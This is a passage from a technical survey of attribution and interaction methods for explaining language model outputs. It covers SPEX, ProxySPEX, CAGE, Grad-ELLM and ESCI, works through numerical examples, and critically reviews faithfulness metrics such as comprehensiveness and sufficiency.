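The blocks save many model runs. For a document with four paragraphs of four sentences each, exact Shapley values for the sentences need all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ masks. Owen values need at most 512, because they only use masks in which at most one paragraph is partly present. A program can also score the paragraphs first, then examine sentences and words only in the important ones.

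Kang and colleagues describe two methods for language models that explain paragraphs first and then smaller units, by Enouen and colleagues (2023) and Paes and colleagues (2024). Kang and colleagues note that neither method explicitly computes interactions. A high score for a sentence shows that it mattered as a whole, but not whether its words acted separately or together.

### Are phrase explanations better than word scores?

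*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026; preprint 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Its experiments use BERT and BART, an older encoder-decoder model, on two tasks, which are deciding whether one sentence follows from another and checking a claim against evidence. Each pair links a token or phrase in one text to one in the other, so the comparison doesn't cover interactions within a sentence, such as "never fails".

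Sun's team formed the phrase pairs by applying a clustering algorithm to the scores for token pairs. They let each kind of explanation use the same number of tokens, since a pair of phrases would otherwise have an unfair advantage over a single word. Three scoring techniques, two models and two datasets gave 12 comparisons.

Phrase pairs did best on sufficiency in 7 of the 12, meaning the model most often kept its prediction when given only the highlighted text. Single tokens did best on comprehensiveness in 7, meaning that removing them changed the prediction most often, and token pairs did best in the other 5. A likely reason is that phrases include connecting words, which make the remaining text more readable but use up part of the token budget when the test removes text.

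Phrase pairs were also the most helpful in 9 of the 12 tests in which a second network learned to predict the first network's outputs, raising the second network's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. The second network stood in for a human reader, so the result is indirect evidence that people would find phrases more useful. On the fact-checking data, it was difficult for either kind of pair to beat randomly chosen tokens on sufficiency. Sun recommends combining the different kinds of explanation, which is reasonable because no kind was best on every measure.

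### A Fourier transform over masks

A Fourier transform can represent interactions without fixing a tree in advance. It works on the value function, which gives the model's score for each mask. Let $m$ be a mask (1 for kept, 0 for removed), and let $k$ be a list of the same length that marks the members of a group. Kang and colleagues write the model's score as

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k), \qquad F(k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_m (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} f(m)$$

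where $\langle m, k\rangle$ counts how many members of the group are still in the text. The formula adds a group's coefficient when that number is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. There is one coefficient $F(k)$ for every group, including the empty one.

We can calculate the coefficients with the half-sums and half-differences of the Haar wavelet. The difference is that we now apply them to the model's outputs instead of its inputs:

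1. We start with the scores for texts that keep "never". They are 2 with "fails" and −1 without it, so the half-sum is 0.5 and the half-difference, taking the score without the word first, is −1.5.
2. For the texts without "never", the scores are −2 and 1. The half-sum is −0.5 and the half-difference is 1.5.
3. We then combine the two half-sums in the same way, which gives 0 for the empty group and −0.5 for "never".
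4. Combining the two half-differences gives 0 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair.

| Group | Coefficient | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty group | 0 | – |
| "never" | −0.5 | 10% |
| "fails" | 0 | 0% |
| "never" and "fails" | 1.5 | 90% |

The variance of the scores is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the one for the empty group. Here the variance is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, and the pair accounts for 90% of it. A negative coefficient for a single word means that keeping the word raises the score on average. For the full text, the formula gives 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 2, which is the correct score.

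This transform suits text because each word is either kept or removed. It doesn't average "never" with "fails", and it doesn't require the words to have similar embeddings or a natural numbering. Every mask produces an input we can give to the model, although it may be ungrammatical. The words in a group can also be at opposite ends of a document.

Integrated gradients, wavelet scores and LIME with a wide bandwidth could not distinguish the model $x_1 x_2$ from $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, but the Fourier coefficients can, because the pair has a coefficient of 0.25 in the first model and 0 in the second. Each single word has a coefficient of −0.25 in both models.

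### Different scores for the same interaction

An interaction index is a rule for turning outputs under many masks into scores for groups of words. The Fourier coefficients contain enough information to calculate all the common indices. For the invented scores, they give the following results:

| Score | "never" | "fails" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | – |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 | – |
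| Banzhaf or Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Möbius coefficient | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shapley or Faith-Banzhaf index, up to pairs | −2 | −3 | 6 |

The Möbius coefficients describe how the score changes as words are put back into the text. The score is 1 with neither word, "never" contributes −2, "fails" contributes −3 and the pair contributes 6, which gives 2 for the full sentence. The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices average each word's effect over texts with and without the other word. For "never", that is the average of −2 and 4, or 1. Two programs may therefore report −2 and 1 for "never" when the model's behaviour is the same.

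In longer texts, the rules can also assign different values to the pair. The Möbius coefficient measures the pair's interaction with every other word removed. The Banzhaf index averages it over all subsets of the other words, and the Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each possible number of remaining words. The two "Faith" indices approximate the value function as closely as possible using groups up to a chosen size, and they weight the masks differently.

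Kang and colleagues also derive the Shapley value from the Fourier coefficients:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(S)}{|S|}$$

Only groups with an odd number of words appear in this sum, so the coefficient of 1.5 for "never fails" has no effect on either word's Shapley value. The scores would be 1 and 0 whatever the coefficient was.

Kang and colleagues prefer to search for Fourier coefficients rather than Möbius coefficients because errors in the outputs affect Fourier coefficients less. A Möbius coefficient for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs. If each output has an independent error, the coefficient's typical error is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks, so most of the errors cancel.

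### How SPEX searches for groups

An exact Fourier transform for 1,000 words would need $2^{1000}$ model runs. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. It also assumes that the important groups are small, usually with no more than five words. These assumptions make it possible to design masks that reveal the important groups without testing every possible group.

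In the two-word example, suppose we run the model only on the text without either word and on the full text, which score 1 and 2. Their half-sum, 1.5, equals the coefficient of the empty group plus that of the pair. Their half-difference, −0.5, equals the coefficient of "never" plus that of "fails". This merging of coefficients is called aliasing. Only one coefficient in each sum is non-zero, so each sum gives us that coefficient's value, but we don't know which group it belongs to.

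To find out, we switch the state of "never" in both masks. The scores are now −1 and −2, so their half-sum is −1.5 and their half-difference is 0.5. Switching a word reverses the sign of exactly those coefficients whose group contains it. Both signs reversed, so the 1.5 belongs to the pair rather than the empty group, and the −0.5 belongs to "never" rather than "fails".

This took four runs, as many as there are masks, so it saved nothing. For long texts, SPEX proceeds as follows:

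1. It draws three random sets of 256 masks. The transform of each set gives 256 sums, each of which merges an enormous number of coefficients. If the large ones are few, many sums contain only one of them.
2. It repeats each set with chosen groups of words switched. Switching one word at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 words. SPEX instead chooses the switches according to a BCH code, an error-correcting code that engineers developed for sending messages over noisy channels. About $5 \log_2 n$ repetitions are then enough.
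3. A decoder reads the pattern of sign changes as a damaged message that spells out the members of a group. Small coefficients in the same sum act as noise. The basic decoder is guaranteed to find the group if the number of its words plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so a pair can tolerate three wrong signs.
4. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from all the sums that contain it. This can leave another sum with only one large coefficient, so the decoder tries again until it finds no more.

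The number of model runs is approximately

$$3 \cdot 2^b \cdot 5 \log_2 n$$

With the main setting of $b = 8$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 38,000 runs. Kang and colleagues list 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 units, because the code only comes in certain lengths and each set also needs one unswitched version. Setting $b$ to 4 reduces the number of runs to 2,688 but leaves only 16 sums per set to separate the coefficients. The design is wasteful for very short texts. They list 16,128 runs for an 11-word sentence, which has only 2,048 masks.

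### Does the sparsity assumption hold?

Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 inputs, because they considered every group up to a given size. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to texts of up to about 2,000 words and tested how well the fitted coefficients predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks for each text. They report the accuracy of these predictions as $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate explains. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average output.

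The table shows results for DistilBERT on film reviews and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DROP and HotpotQA, two collections of questions about passages. "Pairs" is the Faith-Banzhaf index for groups of up to two, which was too slow to compute for the longer texts.

| Input | SPEX | Pairs | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | – | 0.66 | −1.17 |
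| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | – | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |

In every row, SPEX beats the methods that score single words or sentences. Kang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 20% on large inputs, though the lead on the longer DROP passages is only 0.05. Scoring all pairs did slightly better than SPEX on medium-sized HotpotQA inputs. Kernel SHAP's negative results are partly due to the test, because the test masks remove about half the words, while Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to texts with almost all or almost none of their words.

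These results only partly support the sparsity assumption. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX used about 370 coefficients on average to reach its near-perfect fit, which is hardly sparse at 37% of those possible. For the longest reviews it used about 82, a tiny share of those possible, but left 29% of the variance unexplained. On the DROP passages it left between a third and a half unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from many small coefficients or from large ones that the search missed, and we can't tell which from $R^2$.

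Some simple models are also not sparse in the Fourier transform. A model that outputs 1 only when ten particular words are all present has 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude but just one nonzero Möbius coefficient, so SPEX would do badly on it.

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The researchers suggest that these words together recalled the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not test it by rewording the puzzle.

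A partial check used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark that pulling the lever may cause strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. The increase fits the explanation, but the model still failed most of the time, so the sentence was at most a small part of the problem.

### ProxySPEX

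Most large models take too much compute to run tens of thousands of times for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too.

They tested this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, using coefficients from SPEX. For each large coefficient, they removed one member of the group at a time and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, more than 80% were. They had first run SPEX until its surrogate explained over 90% of the variance, so the result comes from cases in which a sparse surrogate already works well.

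ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, adding small decision trees one at a time, each to correct the remaining errors. A branch might test whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is. ProxySPEX can convert the finished trees into Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the language model again, by taking the half-sum and half-difference of the two branches at each split, as in the two-word example. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

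Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. In total computing time, it was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for a larger model that handles images and text. It also explained the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the additive regression that ContextCite uses. With the same number of runs, SPEX matched LASSO only when that number was large. A user with a few thousand runs may therefore do better with a simple additive surrogate than with SPEX.

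The ProxySPEX tests used budgets of 2 to 8 times $n \log_2 n$ model runs, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, the smallest budget is about 1,300 runs, compared with the roughly 20,000 that the ProxySPEX paper cites for SPEX. For 1,000 inputs, it is about 20,000, roughly half of SPEX's 38,000. The formula is a rough guide, so ProxySPEX might need fewer runs, but the texts in the tests had at most 512 words.

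The hierarchy assumption can fail for interactions like the one in "never fails". If "never" had no average effect either, the four scores would be 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 1.5. Splitting the texts by either word would leave two halves that both average 0, so neither split would improve a tree built by looking only one split ahead. With the invented scores, the small effect of "never" makes the first split useful. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees did poorly in simulations where random groups of five had large coefficients and their subsets had none.

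### How the removal operator changes the groups

Every coefficient also depends on what replaces the removed words. In their text experiments, Kang's and Butler's teams both used the placeholder that BERT-style models reserve for unknown words. They did not test whether another replacement would produce the same groups.

Changing one of the invented scores shows how much this could matter. With "fails" deleted, "Her acting never to impress" scored −1. Suppose we replace "fails" with a placeholder instead, and the model treats the gap as a word like "fails" and outputs +1. The other three scores stay the same.

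| Group | Coefficient with deletion | Coefficient with the placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Empty group | 0 | 0.5 |
| "never" | −0.5 | −1 |
| "fails" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "never" and "fails" | 1.5 | 1 |
| Pair's share of the variance | 90% | 44% |

Both columns use the same model and original sentence, but the pair dominates the explanation in the first column and has only the same weight as "never" alone in the second. $R^2$ can be high despite this problem, because the test masks use the same operator as the masks used for fitting.

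Random masks also rarely produce a text that resembles the original. For a 1,000-word text, 95% of masks remove between 469 and 531 words. A surrogate can predict the outputs for these half-erased texts well and still be wrong about the complete one. Users can check this by comparing the surrogate's output for the full text with the original prediction, which requires no extra runs. Checking the operator takes more computation, because users have to repeat the whole analysis with a different replacement and see whether the same groups rank highest.

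## What changes when the model writes long text?

A sentiment classifier gives each altered text one score, and these scores can be compared directly. A chatbot may answer with a thousand tokens, and a small change to the prompt may produce a different answer. Researchers therefore have to choose a number to represent the answer before they can measure the effect of removing words or compute gradients. Each new token also depends on the tokens the chatbot has already written, so part of the prompt's influence on the end of the answer is indirect.

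### Turning an answer into one number

The most common choice is the log-probability of the original answer. The researcher changes the prompt, keeps the answer fixed, and records how probable the model finds each of its tokens in turn. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and an altered prompt $x'$,

$$L(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P(y_j \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 with the full prompt, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 after we remove a sentence from the prompt. $L$ falls by $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, and the first token accounts for all of it. The later tokens are as probable as before because the original first token is still in the model's context. If we had measured only the third token's probability, the removed sentence would have seemed irrelevant.

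A log-probability score measures how likely the model is to produce the exact wording of an answer. If the original answer uses "film" and the altered prompt makes "movie" more likely instead, the score falls even though the meaning is the same. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer from the altered prompt and compare it with the original answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, which presents a system called ESCI, does this in two ways.

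One score measures similarity of meaning. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between the original sentence and any sentence of the new answer. The score stays high when the new answer paraphrases the original sentence, but it may also stay high when the new answer contradicts it. For example, "Her acting never fails to impress" and "Her acting fails to impress" share nearly all their words and would probably get a high similarity.

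The other is entailment. A classifier judges whether the new answer implies the original sentence, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral verdict). The ESCI researchers discard the neutral verdict and compute

$$\frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}} + e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

from the logits for entailment and contradiction. This is risky when the new answer doesn't mention the claim at all. With logits of 0 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 5 for neutral, the classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.7%, but the formula gives 73%.

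The researchers compared explanation methods under all three scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and each method selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The table shows how much of the sentence remained when the model received only the selected facts, minus how much remained when it received all the others, so higher values are better.

| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-probability |
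|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only generated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Random facts | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching selects facts that share words with the sentence and ignores the model. It came sixth of eight methods on entailment, second on similarity and first on log-probability. The log-probability result makes sense because removing a name from the prompt makes that exact name much less probable in the answer. The random baseline is below zero, probably because it selects few facts, so the size of the selection also affects these numbers.

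### Influence through the model's earlier sentences

Suppose that in a prompt, Ann has three boxes of four pens each and gives away two pens. A model writes "Three times four is 12" and then "She has 10 left". The final sentence depends on all three numbers in the prompt, but the model can get the 12 from its own first sentence. If we keep that sentence fixed and remove the number of boxes from the prompt, "She has 10 left" may stay just as probable.

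Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a framework called CAGE. It starts from a table of how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it. With invented numbers, the table for the pens might be:

| Generated sentence | Three boxes | Four pens each | Gives away two | "Three times four is 12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
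| "Three times four is 12" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| "She has 10 left" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Earlier methods of this kind, which Walker and Ewetz call row attributions, ignore the last column. For the final sentence they report 0, 0 and 0.4. CAGE passes the 0.6 back to the sources of the intermediate sentence, which gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The general procedure has three steps:

1. Any ordinary attribution method scores all the earlier text for each generated token or sentence. These scores fill the table.
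2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that the shares in a row add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$.
3. It multiplies the shares along every path from a prompt sentence to the sentence that needs explaining, then adds up the paths:

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

$A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ holds those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. To explain several sentences together, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$.

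The second step gives a score of zero to any prompt sentence that made the output less likely, and rescales the remaining scores into shares. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.02 become 0.5 and 0.5, just as 2 and 2 would. CAGE therefore traces every sentence fully back to the prompt, even if the model wrote it mostly from its own knowledge. Walker and Ewetz defend both rules on practical grounds, since negative values flip sign repeatedly along a path and unnormalised values can explode. In their test with Qwen 3 8B, normalisation clearly helped when the underlying method removed sentences, but made the result slightly worse on both measures when the method combined attention with integrated gradients.

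CAGE also assumes that a sentence passes on the influence of its sources in fixed proportions. If a generated sentence combines two facts and a later sentence uses only one of them, both facts still get credit. A more direct test would remove a prompt sentence and have the model rewrite everything that follows. That would capture the whole effect, but the texts being compared may differ for many reasons. Walker and Ewetz call CAGE a structured abstraction and don't present it as a description of the network's computation.

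### How much does the graph help?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used five underlying methods, including integrated gradients and ReAGent, and three tasks. In the first task, the model listed three of nine facts from its prompt. The second used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. The third used MorehopQA, a collection of questions that take several steps to answer.

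The main test replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat the corresponding row attribution in all 120 comparisons, with an average improvement of 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other two tasks. Some improvements were tiny, such as one method's change from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better) on the fact lists with Qwen 3 8B. With sentence removal on arithmetic and Llama 3 8B, the score improved more, from 0.285 to 0.221.

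The paper's abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, but that figure comes from a different measure, coverage. On the arithmetic problems, coverage is the share of relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE scored higher on coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. Coverage is based on the assumption that the model should use all relevant sentences about equally, so it doesn't test how the model actually used them.

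The coverage metric is also too easy to satisfy. In the paper's example, every second prompt sentence is irrelevant. With three relevant and two irrelevant sentences, an explanation that scores all five equally gives each a share of 0.2. The accepted range is 0.167 to 0.5, so this useless explanation gets perfect coverage. CAGE tends to spread attribution over more sentences, which may account for some of its gain. The deletion results are better evidence, although Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

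Working with sentences keeps the table small. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, a table of single tokens has about 2.5 million entries. Filling it using integrated gradients with 20 steps, the number Walker and Ewetz used, takes about 20,000 gradient computations. Walker and Ewetz average the token scores within each pair of sentences, which can hide one decisive word in a long sentence. The ESCI researchers add up the scores for the token-based methods they test, which favours long sentences.

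### Gradients and attention at each generation step

Methods that produce a new explanation for every generated token need to be fast. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose one called Grad-ELLM, which adapts a method for models that match images with captions. It starts from the attention output at the last position, $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its attention weight, and then works as follows:

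1. It computes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to each entry $c$ of $o$. This gives a weight $w_c$ for each entry.
2. It scores each token by $H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_c w_c \lambda_i v_{ic}\big)$, which drops negative results.
3. It combines the scores from a chosen number of layers and normalises them.
4. It repeats this for each generated token and combines the results.

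For a token with $\lambda_i = 0.5$, $v_i = (3, 1)$ and gradient weights $(2, -1)$, the score is $0.5 \times (6 - 1) = 2.5$. The gradient shows whether the information passed on from the token mattered for this output, which attention weights alone can't show.

But Huang and Chan use the similarity scores from which the model computes its attention weights, not the weights themselves. They rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Similarities of 8, 6 and 2 give attention weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, but rescale to 1, 0.67 and 0. The second token then counts for two thirds as much as the first, although the model gave it about a seventh as much weight. Huang and Chan argue that such tokens probably contain similar information. The rescaled scores may be useful to a reader, but they show which text the model could have used rather than how much it used.

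The method also shares two problems with earlier ones. As with attention weights, a high score for the position of "fails" may partly reflect the influence of "never". The formula omits the influence through intermediate sentences that CAGE was designed to trace.

Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using two sets of film reviews, yes/no questions, questions about stories, and Wikipedia biographies. They compared it with methods including attention, integrated gradients, ReAGent and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's vector at a time. They measured how much the output changed when they removed highly scored text, after adjusting the scores so that each method removed the same expected amount. Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, with 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for the runners-up.

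The first of these leads comes entirely from the yes/no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and most methods scored around 2. Without that dataset, its average would be 0.550, behind attention at 0.567. On the two tasks with longer answers, Grad-ELLM did not come first for either model. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures as in the final comparison, which gives their method an advantage.

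Grad-ELLM's speed is more convincing. For one film review, it took 0.32 seconds with Llama, almost the same as attention. Integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds, ReAGent 17.5 and Value Zeroing 45.2. If each token of a 200-token answer took that long to explain, Grad-ELLM would need about a minute and Value Zeroing two and a half hours.

### Averaging over every possible word

Most removal methods require someone to choose a replacement for the removed word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids the choice by averaging over the model's entire vocabulary. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

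$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)\, B(t)}$$

where $B(t)$ is the probability that token $t$ stands at that position, given the rest of the prompt. A language model that reads from left to right doesn't compute $B(t)$ directly, because it predicts a token only from the ones before it. The researchers get it from Bayes' rule:

$$B(t) \propto P(t \mid \text{earlier tokens}) \times P(\text{later tokens} \mid \text{earlier tokens}, t)$$

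Suppose the response is "Positive" and only three words can fill the gap in "Her acting ___ fails to impress". The probability of "Positive" is 0.9 with "never", 0.8 with "rarely" and 0.1 with "often". If the three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under $B$, the average probability of "Positive" is 0.79 and the score for "never" is $\log(0.9/0.79) = 0.13$. Comparing "never" only with "often" would give $\log 9 = 2.2$.

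The average gives little weight to nonsensical replacements, which is an improvement over masks and random words, but it makes predictable words look unimportant. The formula implies that $A_\mu$ can't exceed $-\log B(p_\mu)$, where $p_\mu$ is the original token. If the rest of the sentence makes "never" certain, its score is 0, however much the answer depends on it. The score measures what a word adds to the information in the rest of the prompt, not whether the model used the word.

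A negative score means the average alternative would have made the response more likely. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was given a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for its launch year, and it gave a garbled reply. A piece of the label "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's top alternative suggested the word "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label, the reply became more coherent. They infer that the "Passage/Question" format was rare in the training data, but one repaired prompt is weak evidence for that.

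The paper covers eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters and only seven prompts. On six of the models, the researchers compared their scores with LIME, ReAGent, gradient times input and two other methods, and report that theirs were usually better or close. Seven prompts are enough to demonstrate the method but too few to rank it against the others.

The method also takes a great deal of computation. For a 40-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it has to evaluate about two million altered prompts. The researchers suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens, but they have not yet tried this. The method also requires the model's log-probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

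### When only the generated text is available

Without probabilities, an explanation method can only compare whole answers. ESCI does most of this work in advance. For each language model to be explained, it collects prompts and answers, splits them into sentences and trains two further networks.

The first is an energy-based model, which gives a prompt and answer a single number, the energy. Lower energy means that the two fit together better. Training lowers the energy $E$ of real pairs relative to false ones by minimising

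$$-\log \frac{h(\text{real})}{h(\text{real}) + \sum h(\text{false})}, \qquad h = e^{-E/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the energies count. With $\tau = 1$, an energy of 1 for the real pair and 3 for one false pair gives a loss of 0.13. Some false pairs contain answers by people or other models, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine parts of a prompt with parts of an unrelated answer, which teaches it which sentences belong together.

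The network needed training on both style and matching parts to reach its highest accuracy. It distinguished the true source of a sentence from a decoy on the same topic 57.2% of the time after training on style alone, 84.2% after training on matching parts alone, and 95.4% after training on both.

The second network, the interpreter, selects the prompt sentences behind a chosen output sentence. It learns to make selections so that the energy is low when the output sentence is paired with the selected sentences and high when it is paired with the rest, with a penalty for selecting too many. Once trained, it explains new answers without querying the language model.

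In the biography test with Llama, ESCI's entailment score was 0.108, below the 0.131 for LIME on generated text. With access to probabilities, LIME reached 0.149 and leave-one-out 0.123. ESCI's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer calls to the language model when there are many prompts to explain. Its training takes 20,000 calls, while LIME uses 1,000 for each prompt in this set-up, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. Leave-one-out needs only about 16 calls per prompt, because the prompts average about 15 sentences, so ESCI would use fewer calls than leave-one-out only after about 1,250 prompts. ESCI also needs separate training for each task.

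Low energy shows that two sentences tend to go together in the model's answers, not that one caused the other, and the researchers describe their approach as observational. For one sentence of an answer about why people say "half a dozen", ESCI gave 0.82 of the credit to the instruction "Explain like I'm five" and 0.18 to the question. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the same prompt, it gave 0.20 and 0.80. Both splits could be reasonable, since the question determines the topic and the instruction determines the style. To decide between them, we would have to remove each sentence and say whether we wanted to explain the claim or its wording.

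### When the model already knows the answer

Removal methods also have difficulty when the prompt contains information that the model learned in training. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, a model asked for the capital will probably still answer "Paris" without the document. The document then gets a score near zero, although it contains the answer.

The biography test shows how hard this is to detect. The researchers told the models to use only the listed facts. When they removed the facts that ESCI had selected, Llama's new biographies still scored 0.512 for entailing the original sentence. The researchers attribute this to knowledge stored in the model's weights. Part of the reason may be the missing neutral verdict, since a biography that omits the claim can score around 0.5. Reporting the neutral verdicts would help distinguish the two explanations.

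Rescaling the scores can make the problem worse. For log-probability, ESCI sets the score to 1 for the full prompt and 0 for no prompt. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.95 with the full prompt, 0.90 with no prompt and 0.925 with one sentence removed. The rescaled score is then about 0.5, as if that sentence supplied half of the answer, although removing it lowered the probability by only 0.025.

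A user can check whether the answer depends on the documents by running the model once more with the same question and no documents. If the original answer is still about as probable, the model could produce it without them, and the relative scores of their sentences mean little. The documents may still support the answer even if they did not cause it.

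## How is faithfulness measured, and what distorts the score?

Lyu and colleagues list six kinds of test for faithfulness, including checks against mathematical axioms and for robustness. Most researchers use a removal test, which takes out the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. The result depends on whether those words mattered, but also on how many words the tester removes, what replaces them, how the model handles broken text and how its tokenizer splits words.

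### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, made two removal measures standard. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation marks as important. Then

$$\mathrm{comp} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \mathrm{suff} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model sees only them. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

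Suppose the invented scores for "never fails" are logits, so the full sentence's score of 2 is a probability of 0.88, and an explanation marks only "never". Removing that word leaves "Her acting fails to impress", which scores −2, a probability of 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the model gives "never" alone a probability of 0.40, sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. By these measures, "never" is necessary for the output but far from enough to produce it alone.

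Most explanations score every token, so the tester has to decide how many count as important. The usual way around this is to average over a set $K$ of cut-offs:

$$\overline{\mathrm{comp}} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \big[p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

where $r_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. The average for sufficiency has the same form. In the example, leave-one-out ranks "fails" second. Removing both words brings the probability back up to 0.73, so comprehensiveness is 0.15 at this cut-off and the average is 0.46. If "never" alone has a sufficiency of 0.48 and "never fails" has 0.08, that average is 0.28.

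Sufficiency can be negative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a film review that a model rated more positive when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the whole text. Averaging over a dataset can hide such cases, because scores of 0.3 and −0.3 for two texts average to 0, which looks perfect.

Kamp and colleagues measured the sufficiency of human-marked words for the correct label. Across their tasks, the average score was generally positive for BERT but generally negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. They suggest that the models may react differently to missing connecting words. A sufficiency score therefore partly reflects how a model handles fragments, which makes it risky to compare two models' scores.

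### Lost evidence or damaged text

Removing words can lower the model's score because the model loses evidence it was using or because it handles damaged text badly. Damage usually makes an explanation look better on comprehensiveness, because removing almost anything lowers the model's score, and worse on sufficiency, because the few remaining words hardly form a text.

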